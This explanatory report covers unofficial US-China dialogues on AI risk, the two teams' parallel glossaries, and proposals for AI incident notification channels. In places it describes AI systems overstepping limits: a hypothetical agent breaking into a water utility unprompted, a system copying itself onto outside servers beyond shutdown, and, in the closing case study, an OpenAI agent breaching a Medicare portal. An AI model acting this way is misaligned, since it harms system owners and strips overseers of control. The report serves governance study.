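# Unofficial US-China dialogues on AI incidents, crisis communication and confidence-building

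## What the unofficial dialogues are and who holds them

Since October 2019, American and Chinese experts who hold no government office have met roughly twice a year to discuss how artificial intelligence could cause or worsen a crisis between their countries. A recurring worry is that one country's AI system will malfunction, or a third party will misuse it, and the other country will mistake the resulting damage for an attack. The two governments did not hold their first official meeting on AI until May 2024, in Geneva. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they agreed in September 2026 to set up a China-US AI Dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

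The longest-running unofficial series belongs to the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Scientists meet separately in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy that also covers AI. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, hosts forums and keeps a record of who is talking to whom.

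### Tracks and confidence-building measures

Diplomats classify such meetings by who takes part. Track I means talks between governments, such as the Geneva meeting. Track 1.5 mixes officials and private experts. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American organisation, brought together about 40 Chinese officials, think-tank scholars and American business figures under that name in Beijing on 25 August 2026. The agenda included cooperation on AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Track II means talks among private experts and former officials only, such as the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue.

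Much of these groups' discussion concerns confidence-building measures. These are steps short of a treaty, such as advance notice or a contact point, that lower the risk of one state misreading another. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team at the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, suggests one in a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Each country would tell the other before holding a peacetime exercise with drone swarms or other autonomous systems, and would afterwards share what it had learned about safety. This would give both sides some assurance that they would not mistake a drill for the start of a war, without requiring either to give up weapons.

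### What unofficial status allows and what it rules out

R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that Track II lets private experts try out ideas on which the two countries' policies might overlap. Governments keep "total deniability" because no official proposed the ideas, and officials can still adopt any part that looks useful. Track II also helps, he added, because people in government rarely have a hundred hours to spend in discussion or the time to write fifty-page studies.

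The freedom of unofficial talks is clearest in the war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution and wrote many of the scenarios, described them in a 2025 Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. The teams' first attempt already included AI and nuclear use. Schneider wrote the cases so that players could not tell whether the accident was China's or America's, and at in-person meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Serving officers seem unlikely to do this, since anything they said about a nuclear scenario would probably be taken as a hint of real plans.

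The experts' agreements do not bind anyone. John Allen, who led the American side at the start, wrote in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), which presented the first results, that the shared understandings were those of the experts involved and not necessarily of their governments. So when one of these groups announces a consensus, it reflects the views of thirty or forty people. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said in the China Daily report that even a thin official dialogue, by contrast, matters because it shows that the top leadership in Beijing has approved the subject.

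These dialogues are private, but they still have links to government. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) reports that Brookings and CISS invited official observers to their meetings and sent summary reports to government departments. The American members of another Track II series on military AI, which met in Thailand in May 2024, saw Pentagon officials before they left and planned to see them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One of them, a former senior official, assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, but did not mind because a written report would get their points to Beijing faster.

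This closeness to government gives the ideas a chance of reaching officials, but it also leaves some doubt about whose ideas they are. In a prize essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li notes that Chinese institutions in this field are closer to the state than their Western counterparts, so Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent analysis or an official line.

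### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Participants give slightly different but compatible accounts of how the series began. Chris Meserole, who helped launch it while at Brookings, recalled at the Brookings webinar that there was already much talk of an AI arms race in 2018. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had startled people, and Washington and Beijing had very little contact on AI. Meserole and his colleagues reasoned that AI norms might start between two powers and spread to others, as nuclear weapons norms had. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, dated the start to July 2019, when Brookings approached the former diplomat Fu Ying after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum. Andrew Forrest, founder of Australia's Minderoo Foundation, described a conversation he had in the late 2010s with "a very senior leader".

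Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* states that Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute, both private bodies, have paid for the meetings. Private funding probably helped the series outlast changes of administration in Washington. But Xiao said at the webinar that each new batch of sanctions made the talks harder to hold.

Fu and Allen led the early rounds. Fu had been China's vice minister of foreign affairs and chaired CISS. Allen, a retired four-star Marine general, had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan and was then president of Brookings. Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, later took over the American team, whose regular members include Edelman, Schneider and Ryan Hass, the director of Brookings' China center. Xiao has attended on the Chinese side since the first round. Other Chinese regulars include Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity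 scholar from Shanghai, and the CISS fellows Dong Ting and Sun Chenghao.

The fullest list of names comes from the tenth round, held in Bali in June 2024, and shows how much the range of participants had widened by then. CISS (2024) mentions a professor of military law, an executive of the American AI company Anthropic and a researcher from the National Defense University. The researcher's affiliation doesn't quite fit the definition of Track II, because the university is part of the Pentagon.

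The first three rounds were held in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and, because of the pandemic, online in October 2020. After Beijing, the teams held all their in-person rounds in third countries. The ninth round was in Munich on 18 February 2024, the tenth in Bali that June and the eleventh in Venice on 7 October, where more than 30 people took part, according to CISS (2024). The twelfth was in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), and the thirteenth was in Dubai that November. Over 40 members attended the fourteenth, in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, according to CISS (2026). That meeting is the latest on public record, and *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still gave the total as 14 in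 June 2026.

The topics have changed considerably over those years. The first three rounds were about weapons. According to Fu and Allen, the teams discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never strike, how much human oversight such weapons need, what data their makers may train them on, and what part the two countries should play in writing international norms. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on a five-level scale of autonomy. The Venice round covered disinformation and catastrophic risk from advanced AI. In Dubai, according to CISS (2025), the teams worked on a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers, the meaning of "loss of control", and the threat from non-state groups. The 2026 Munich round returned to all three and added biological security. The Dubai and Munich meetings also covered nuclear questions.

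The technology changed in those years, which must account for much of this. But the newer subjects are also easier to discuss. Xiao and Zhu suggested in 2024 that consensus might be easier to reach on broad questions of governance than on military security. Unlike a better drone, a terrorist with a dangerous model threatens both countries.

How the teams worked may matter as much as what they discussed. They published nothing for the first fourteen months. They left time for dinners and side conversations, which Meserole thought helped once the pandemic forced the talks online. In the early rounds, each side circulated memos in advance, and Meserole rated highest those that explained how AI systems fail. The reasoning is that if Americans believe Chinese engineers do not understand the dangers, they will expect China to field unsafe systems quickly and be tempted to cut corners to keep up,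 and vice versa. A memo that shows an understanding of these failures removes that excuse. The early rounds also exposed a problem with terminology, and the teams went on to write parallel glossaries, which appear side by side in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

### Concordia AI

Brian Tse, a former affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, founded Concordia AI, which hosts forums in Shanghai at the World AI Conference, China's largest AI gathering. According to China Focus, it ran a forum on AI safety and governance there in 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 it ran another on frontier and agentic AI, where the speakers included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan. These forums are international events, unlike closed meetings between two national teams.

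Concordia also tracks what other groups are doing. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a survey it published in May 2024, counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two dealt mainly with frontier safety, meaning the dangers of the most advanced models. By comparison, the survey put the number of dialogues of every kind between China and the United States alone at 40 or more. The survey found that most participants were foreign-policy and military experts, with few scientists, company employees or specialists in biosecurity or cybersecurity.

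Concordia also covers the official talks in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. When the two presidents announced an official AI dialogue in May 2026, Wagner and Lindblad's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) collected the reactions of Chinese experts and noted that these were not government policy. It gives readers who don't read Chinese a rare view of the debate in Beijing.

Concordia also writes policy papers with foreign institutes. Li's essay lists one on international scientific assessments of AI risk, written with the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and another on AI safety as a global public good, written with Carnegie and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. According to the 2024 survey, Concordia's proposals for working with China tend towards shared safety standards, joint evaluations and academic collaboration.

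### The scientists and the digital economy group

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring researchers together. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first two meetings, in October 2023 and March 2024. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, runs the series. According to China Focus, there have been five sessions, held first at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

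The first two meetings both ended in joint declarations. These covered dangers ranging from misinformation to terrorists using AI to build weapons of mass destruction and a loss of control that could end in human extinction. The best-known statement, issued in Beijing in March 2024, names five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including autonomous self-replication and AI-enabled weapons development. The Shanghai session of July 2025 took up deception by AI systems. The signatories' authority comes from having built the field, and some also advise their governments, but someone still has to test whether AI systems cross the red lines and enforce the limits.

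The National Committee's digital economy dialogue is more commercial. The committee and the China-U.S. Green Fund held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025, with former officials, academics and industry people on both sides. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the national semiconductor association. Participants discussed chips, AI and wireless networks, and agreed on a single text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Most of it concerns trade, but one recommendation on AI bears directly on crises: neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure.

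The committee reserves crisis prevention itself for a separate annual Track II dialogue on strategic security, which held its fifteenth round in Guizhou the same month, according to *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials* (2025).

### How the four compare

| | Who takes part | Subject | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | Security scholars, former officials, a few company staff | Military AI at first, now also loss of control and misuse | Separate essays, parallel glossaries, reports to governments |
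| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Leading AI scientists, some industry and policy people | Dangers of the most advanced models | Joint public statements |
| National Committee digital economy dialogue | Former officials, academics, industry | Chips, AI, wireless networks, trade controls | One agreed list of recommendations to both governments |
| Concordia AI | Its own staff, with international speakers at its forums | AI safety in China and abroad | Surveys, a newsletter, forums, papers with foreign institutes |

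The last column shows that the closer a group's subject is to the armed forces, the less its two sides sign together. Fu and Allen published two essays under one headline. The glossary consists of two lists. Sisson's paper on military AI appears with separately signed replies from members of both teams. The scientists and the digital economy group, by contrast, each produce a single text. The reason is probably caution more than disagreement, since a joint statement about weapons could later be quoted against either government.

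The second column points to a more practical gap. Experts on how armed forces behave in a crisis and experts on how advanced models fail mostly attend different dialogues, which fits what Concordia found in 2024. The Anthropic executive in Bali was an exception. In October 2025, participants in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' dialogue asked for a high-level dialogue on loss of control, which would fill part of the gap. It would bring together the leading laboratories and AI safety experts and be shielded from swings in the bilateral relationship.

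## Shared terminology and the two parallel glossaries

Any dialogue on loss of control would soon raise the question of what the phrase means. The American team at the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue uses the phrase for an AI system that people can no longer direct or oversee. The Chinese team also uses it for an AI model that helps a terrorist learn to build a weapon, even if the model did just what its user asked. The two teams have spent years writing down differences like this.

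The teams produced two glossaries, which have different authors, appear on different websites and have never been merged. People often describe them as a single shared glossary. Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, attributed the phrase "shared glossary" to Kahl, and Forrest spoke of a "common glossary" at the Brookings webinar. Kahl said at the webinar that the teams had worked together to build "a glossary", which may have added to the confusion.

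### Why the teams compared definitions

Kahl said that participants noticed early on that they could not be sure what the other side thought about critical questions without shared definitions. Some on the Chinese side hoped to solve this by negotiating a single list. Xiao pointed out that the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult talks, and asked why China and the United States could not do something similar. By February 2023 the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, according to CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024). The report says that 25 of these terms had reached "joint interpretation" but does not explain what that means.

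In Munich in February 2024, the teams began with six terms: lethality, weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems, unmanned systems, human-machine interaction, and the pair "autonomy and automation". As Brookings describes it, they compared what each government's agencies had published about these terms. They did not look for shared definitions. This makes sense for private experts, who cannot change what the Pentagon means by an autonomous weapon. A compromise wording would have described neither government's policy and hidden the disagreements that an official needs to know about in a crisis.

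The glossaries by the Brookings Institution (2024) and in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) both came out in August 2024. They have nearly the same 26 headings in the same order, from weapons to the "chain of decision", so the teams did agree on which terms to include and how to order them.

The two teams moved from hardware terms to risk terms in Munich in February 2025, where they proposed 20 new terms and each side defined nine, according to CISS. The American team added its nine definitions to its glossary on 15 March, and CISS published a separate report a week later. The American team added one more term on 20 January 2026. It was almost certainly "loss of control", because CISS posted a Chinese definition of that term the same day, under the title *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

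### The definitions side by side

Some of the two teams' definitions differ only in wording. Both define an unmanned system, in nearly the same words, as an electro-mechanical system that carries out missions with no human operator on board. Their definitions of the three terms below differ more.

| Term | American glossary | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator could override it | Two classes. "Unacceptable" weapons are lethal, act without human control for the whole mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways people cannot predict. "Acceptable" ones stay under human control and let people intervene at any time |
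| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control | People confirm at critical points, such as when verifying the target and before the strike |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | The system does not operate in line with the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

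The American definition of an autonomous weapon comes from a Pentagon directive and only describes a type of machine. The Chinese text comes from a working paper that China submitted to United Nations arms talks in 2022, and it proposes what to ban and what to regulate. A missile that circles over a battlefield, finds an enemy radar and destroys it, with no way for anyone to call it back, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It does not seem to be "unacceptable" under the Chinese one, which appears to require all five traits, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. It is not "acceptable" either, since nobody can intervene. The difference therefore affects which weapons a rule would cover. A ban on the "unacceptable" class would restrict armies little, because few would want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped.

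The Chinese definition of meaningful human control is stricter than the American one. If a commander knows that the only ships in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, and fires a well-tested missile that chooses which one to hit, the strike could satisfy the American definition because the commander made an informed decision. It would not satisfy the Chinese definition, because nobody confirmed the particular target beforehand. Investigators from the two countries could therefore agree on every fact about the strike and still disagree about whether a human was in control. Neither definition is official, though. The American one comes from a 2015 think-tank paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, and the Chinese team notes that the phrase is "not an official military term". The Pentagon itself requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

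The two glossaries differ most on loss of control. Suppose a hospital's AI system starts to discharge patients too early because it is pursuing the wrong goal, and engineers switch it off within a minute. This is loss of control under the Chinese definition, which includes any failure to operate as people intended, but not under the American one, because people could still direct the system. The Chinese text also includes extremists using AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons, which Americans would normally call misuse.

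The passage on weapons knowledge comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. China's most influential AI standards body released the framework in September 2025 (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*), so this broad usage extends beyond one dialogue team. The framework also describes an AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. The American definition mentions deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes of loss of control. Both sides would therefore apply the term to a system that copied itself onto outside servers and that nobody could shut down.

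Li Qiang, the scholar of military law who wrote the Chinese text, also suggests borrowing two tests from international law that courts have used to decide whether a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports. A state has "overall control" if, besides funding or arming the group, it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the acts. Li proposes replacing the armed group with "the AI system" in these tests. If governments adopted the effective-control test, a state in a crisis could disown any damage that its AI agent had done without a specific order.

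According to CISS, the teams were still clarifying the term when they met the month after the two definitions were published.

### Escalation and strategic stability

The 2024 Chinese glossary has no entry for escalation or strategic stability, which the American team did not define until 2025. The American team defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of military activity that crosses a significant threshold. Escalation is intentional if the state meant to cross the threshold, and unintentional if it did not mean to or did not foresee that it would.

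A threshold counts as significant if "one or more of the participants" considers it so. So if China considers a drone flight over a certain reef to cross such a threshold, the flight is an escalation even if nobody in Washington knew the threshold existed. The two governments could adopt this definition and still surprise each other in a crisis. To avoid that, they would have to tell each other where their thresholds are, which is much more sensitive than agreeing on a definition.

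The American team defines "strategic stability" as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. Nuclear strategists often use the term more narrowly, to mean that neither side would gain by striking first with nuclear weapons. If one country had a rational incentive to seize an island with conventional forces, the situation would be unstable under the American definition but could be stable under the narrower one.

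### Testing two of the American definitions

The American glossary applies the term "catastrophic risk" to events that would permanently harm 20% or more of a country's people, or would at once make 50% or more of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even temporarily.

These thresholds give odd results. A pandemic that killed 5% of the population, about 17 million people in the United States or 70 million in China, would not meet the population test. It could still qualify if it left another 15% permanently injured or shut down half the country's infrastructure. But a power failure that shut down half of a country's infrastructure for one day would qualify even if nobody died. The definition of existential risk applies the same percentages to the whole world, so a one-day shutdown of half the world's infrastructure would count as existential. Most people who use that word mean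 human extinction or something close to it.

The footnote for the percentages cites *How Much Is Enough?*, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith's book on American defence planning in the 1960s. Planners at the time used similar figures for the share of the Soviet population and industry that American nuclear forces had to be able to destroy to deter an attack. This helps explain the results, because the numbers measured nuclear retaliation, which would kill people and destroy industry together, whereas a pandemic mainly kills people and a cyberattack mainly destroys industry.

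The definition of an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" covers two situations. In the first, a design flaw or technical failure in an AI-powered military asset sets off a technological chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all. In the second, a government uses such an asset, whether deliberately, accidentally or without authorisation, when governments have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate the situation or whether the other side's escalation is intentional.

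Suppose a software fault sends an American patrol drone into Chinese airspace, where it runs out of fuel and crashes. This is a technical failure, but it has not set off a chain reaction. It could set one off if Chinese air defences responded automatically and other American systems then reacted to them. Otherwise, whether the incident qualifies depends on the part of the definition about confidence. The flight could count as an accidental use that has led to a crisis if Beijing cannot tell whether Washington sent the drone on purpose, but not if Washington calls at once and Beijing believes the explanation.

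This reasonably describes what makes such an event dangerous, but it would be a poor rule for when to call, because the American officer on duty would have to guess how confident people in Beijing were. A notification rule would work better if it depended on facts the officer could check, such as whether the drone had crossed a border.

### No definition of an AI incident

Neither the American glossary nor the 2024 Chinese glossary has an entry for "AI incident". The Chinese text on loss of control calls for a stronger emergency response to "incidents where AI loses control" but does not define an incident. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao called in June 2026 for better communication channels "regarding major AI incidents" but did not define the term either.

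The terms the American team did define do not fill the gap. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese water utility's network without being told to, and the company can still shut it down. This is not a catastrophic risk as the glossary defines it, and it is not a military crisis, because the agent is not a military asset. It counts as loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the agent did not operate as people intended, but not under the American one. Beijing might therefore expect a call that nobody in Washington thought to make, and take the silence as a sign that the Americans were hiding something.

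Governments can notify each other without a definition, since an official who is worried enough can call, but they lack a shared expectation of when they should call. A short list of agreed examples might create that expectation sooner than a definition would, and the teams already have practice working through scenarios together.

### What the exercise achieved

Dong Ting joined the dialogue in 2023 through its terminology working group. Dong said at the webinar that discussing terms had given the two sides "conceptual meeting points" when more substantive talks were becoming difficult. Comparing definitions let them see where their ideas of risk diverged. Xu quotes Dong as saying, "It's about understanding why we define things differently." The comparison of meaningful human control supports Dong's point, since it shows when each side expects a person to decide.

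Forrest went much further, crediting the glossary's publication for the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The evidence for this is weak. The two teams had reached the same understanding before the official talks of May 2024, months before either glossary came out, and neither August 2024 list has an entry on nuclear command.

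A more basic objection is that no government or standards body has to use either list. The Brookings Institution says that none of the American definitions is official and that official policy will supersede them. This matters less for the many entries that quote official documents. The American team drew on Pentagon directives, and the Chinese team drew on the People's Liberation Army's dictionary and national standards. The Chinese working group also included two professors from the army's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. The Chinese list could help an American officer understand what a Chinese counterpart probably means by "command and control".

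But most of the entries with official sources are about weapons, computing and command. The American glossary cites no government document for "loss of control", "strategic stability" or "out-of-control military crisis", the terms officials would most need in an emergency. Governments may also have reasons not to settle these definitions. Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that defining AI risk has itself become a field of international competition, in which countries and companies promote the accounts that suit their interests. Dong sees this as a necessary stage of learning about an uncertain technology.

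## Incident notification and crisis communication

Whatever definitions the two governments use, they would need to know who will send a warning about an AI failure, who will read it and what it should contain. Participants in the dialogues have made several proposals about this.

Four terms are easy to confuse. If an American company's AI system disables the cranes at a Chinese port, the law may require the company to tell an American regulator, which is mandatory incident reporting. Washington may then choose to send Beijing a prompt message, which is incident notification. If Beijing asks whether other ports are in danger, and the two governments keep talking to prevent escalation, that is crisis communication. A hotline is the standing link that carries such messages.

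Washington can only notify Beijing of AI incidents it knows about, so domestic reporting rules matter. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. New York's sets a limit of about 72 hours, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The EU's code of practice allows companies 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Future of Life Institute, 2025). There is less guidance on when one government should tell another about an incident. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs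 international handling.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to use it to notify each other of nuclear accidents. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) suggests an AI version of the 1971 agreement, which could run over existing lines. It could also require notice of major training runs or new AI-enabled military systems, much as the 1971 agreement required notice of planned missile launches.

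### Where a warning fits into a crisis

In the joint paper to which Kahl, Sun and Xiao replied, Melanie Sisson of Brookings describes how a military crisis involving AI might unfold in four phases. In the initiation phase, an AI-enabled system fails or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way. In the action phase, the system does something, and in the effect phase, that action harms people, infrastructure, armed forces or the natural environment. In the response phase, the harmed country tries to limit the damage, engages the other country's forces or retaliates. If it responds with AI-enabled systems, those may fail too, and the crisis can escalate further.

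Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure. In the first, the AI model contains an error that engineers can identify. In the second, they cannot identify the error because the model is a black box or has become malicious. In the third, a natural phenomenon such as a solar storm distorts the signals the system receives. Sisson also lists four kinds of government use: intentional disruption, intentional destruction, and accidental or unauthorised versions of each. Flooding a radar with false signals would be disruption, and bombing it would be destruction.

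The affected country sees only the action and its effects. If a radar fails, its operators may not know whether the cause was a solar storm, a software bug or an order from the other government. A notification would therefore be most useful before the affected country responds, and it should include whatever the sender knows about how the event began.

Sisson offers three ways to decide which causes of a crisis to address first. Governments could multiply the probability of each by the seriousness of the harm. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system, such as surveillance or command and control, leads to a crisis. Or they could begin with the most mature systems, meaning those closest to military use. Sisson concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate probability, and Sun calls it "incalculable" because there is too little data on real AI failures in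 armed forces. Sun adds that no list of scenarios will be complete and that ranking by maturity could miss a technology that advances suddenly. Sun would start with mature systems and keep monitoring the others.

Sun's objection seems right, but it matters less for notification than for deciding what to regulate. An officer reporting a drone failure does not need to know how likely the failure was. Sun also suggests a detailed log of errors, sorted by type and impact. If the two countries compared even a few entries, they would begin to collect the data that Sun says is missing, though neither military is likely to share a full list of its weapons' faults.

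### What the message should contain and whether to believe it

Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, makes the most specific proposal in the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues. Qi wants a channel only for clarifying anomalies. The two sides would use it to clarify whether a dangerous event linked to AI is real, faked or spreading, but not to settle blame. A message would have five fields: the time window, the affected sector, the sender's preliminary confidence in attribution, signs of spoofing, and the steps taken to contain the problem.

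The form is short enough for an official to fill in before an investigation is finished. This is an advantage. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns that deadlines that assume a completed analysis tend to produce premature and unreliable reports. But the third field fits poorly with the aim of settling blame later. A government that writes "our company's system, high confidence" has admitted a good deal, and its lawyers would probably want to leave the field blank.

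Kahl mostly proposes preparations to make before an incident. Neither country can easily tell from outside whether a drone or satellite runs on AI software, so limits on such weapons would be hard to verify, and Kahl looks for steps that are worth taking anyway. The two countries would agree on a joint taxonomy of failures and incidents, and on a standard procedure for communicating when an AI-enabled military platform has unintended effects. They would also give advance notice of exercises, pledge that a human will authorise any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime, and promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

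A joint taxonomy could build on existing work. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body sorted security incidents in generative AI services into ten categories, including data leaks, cyberattacks and "content security breaches", according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). In China, a content security breach can mean that a chatbot has produced politically forbidden text. Washington would be unlikely to consider that an emergency, so the negotiators would have to remove categories as well as add them.

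A crisis message only helps if the recipient believes it is authentic. Kahl wants both governments to promise not to use AI to imitate or manipulate official communications, and to agree on ways to verify text and voice messages. Sun wants crisis channels to include technical means of distinguishing a genuine malfunction from a hostile act. This is much harder than verifying a voice, because a country that attacked on purpose could call the attack a malfunction, and the evidence to the contrary would probably be in its own computer logs.

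Dong is more concerned about fakes that spread outside official channels. A false video can inflame the public within hours, while forensic experts need days or weeks to check it. Dong proposes expanding the existing crisis mechanisms to give the two governments a few hours to consult before either responds politically. The proposal is modeled on the Washington-Moscow hotline, which was set up after the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. Dong credits the hotline with giving leaders time to think on more than one occasion.

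### Who should be at the other end

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes that the relevant agencies start by designating AI emergency contact points, which could later grow into a formal crisis mechanism. The agencies would use them to communicate about matters such as unexpected behaviour by frontier models, serious AI-enabled cyber events, large failures in critical infrastructure and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

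The difficulty is what Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap". The people who understand the most advanced models work mainly in companies, universities and specialist safety groups, but only governments can manage a national crisis. A diplomat may not understand the message, and an engineer who does cannot speak for the government. In the reply to Sisson that CISS posted in November 2025, Xiao called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Xiao's proposal is more modest, since two agencies can exchange names and phone numbers with very little trust.

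Participants in the digital economy dialogue had also asked for contact points in October 2025. In their consensus agreement, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, they called official contacts on digital issues "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained". They wanted contact points that would survive political transitions and bureaucratic change, formal links between Track II and official talks, and more technical experts on government delegations. They did not propose an incident notification scheme.

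The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so an American message about an "AI safety incident" could reach a Chinese official as an "AI security incident", which sounds more like an attack. Qi's form would reduce this risk because it asks for details of the incident and does not depend on a label.

The most detailed designs come from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, and not from a dialogue. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh offer a provisional design written after the presidents' summit of May 2026. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. This definition would exclude a model that gradually gets worse.

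Elmgren and Koh would put civilian agencies in charge. One option is for the State Department to run the American end of the line with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. Each pair would combine diplomatic authority with technical knowledge, which would help address the gap Xiao identifies. Officials would also use the line for regular exchanges outside emergencies. The line would be voluntary and carry only technical facts, with no discussion of attribution, so Qi's third field would have to be dropped.

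They would leave "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" to other mechanisms, which would stop the channel from becoming a place to trade accusations. But in the first hours, when officials would most need to ask, they often would not know whether a state was responsible. The word "clearly" presumably means the channel would still cover doubtful cases, but a government that suspects an attack may not want to tell the suspected attacker how much damage it has suffered.

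*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written by Godek and Elmgren for IAPS, proposes a broader arrangement with both military and civilian subgroups. Officials would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews could be especially valuable because each side could ask whether the other's first message had been true. A government that expected such questions would have more reason to be careful in its first message.

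### The Medicare breach as a test case

An incident in Australia suggests how these proposals might work. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

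If the portal had been Chinese and everything had happened on the same dates, an American official could have filled in Qi's form roughly as follows, using what OpenAI knew on 10 September.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time window | About an hour on 19 June, Chinese time |
| Affected sector | Public health insurance (a statistics portal). No evidence of access to personal information |
| Confidence in attribution | High. OpenAI traced the breach to its own agent |
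| Signs of spoofing | None known |
| Containment steps | No evidence of continuing access. The portal's operator still needs to fix the vulnerability |

This message would have been useful but perhaps incomplete. Two weeks after the email, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other Australian government systems were potentially compromised. The United States would have had to send a correction, and Chinese officials might have wondered what else the first message had left out.

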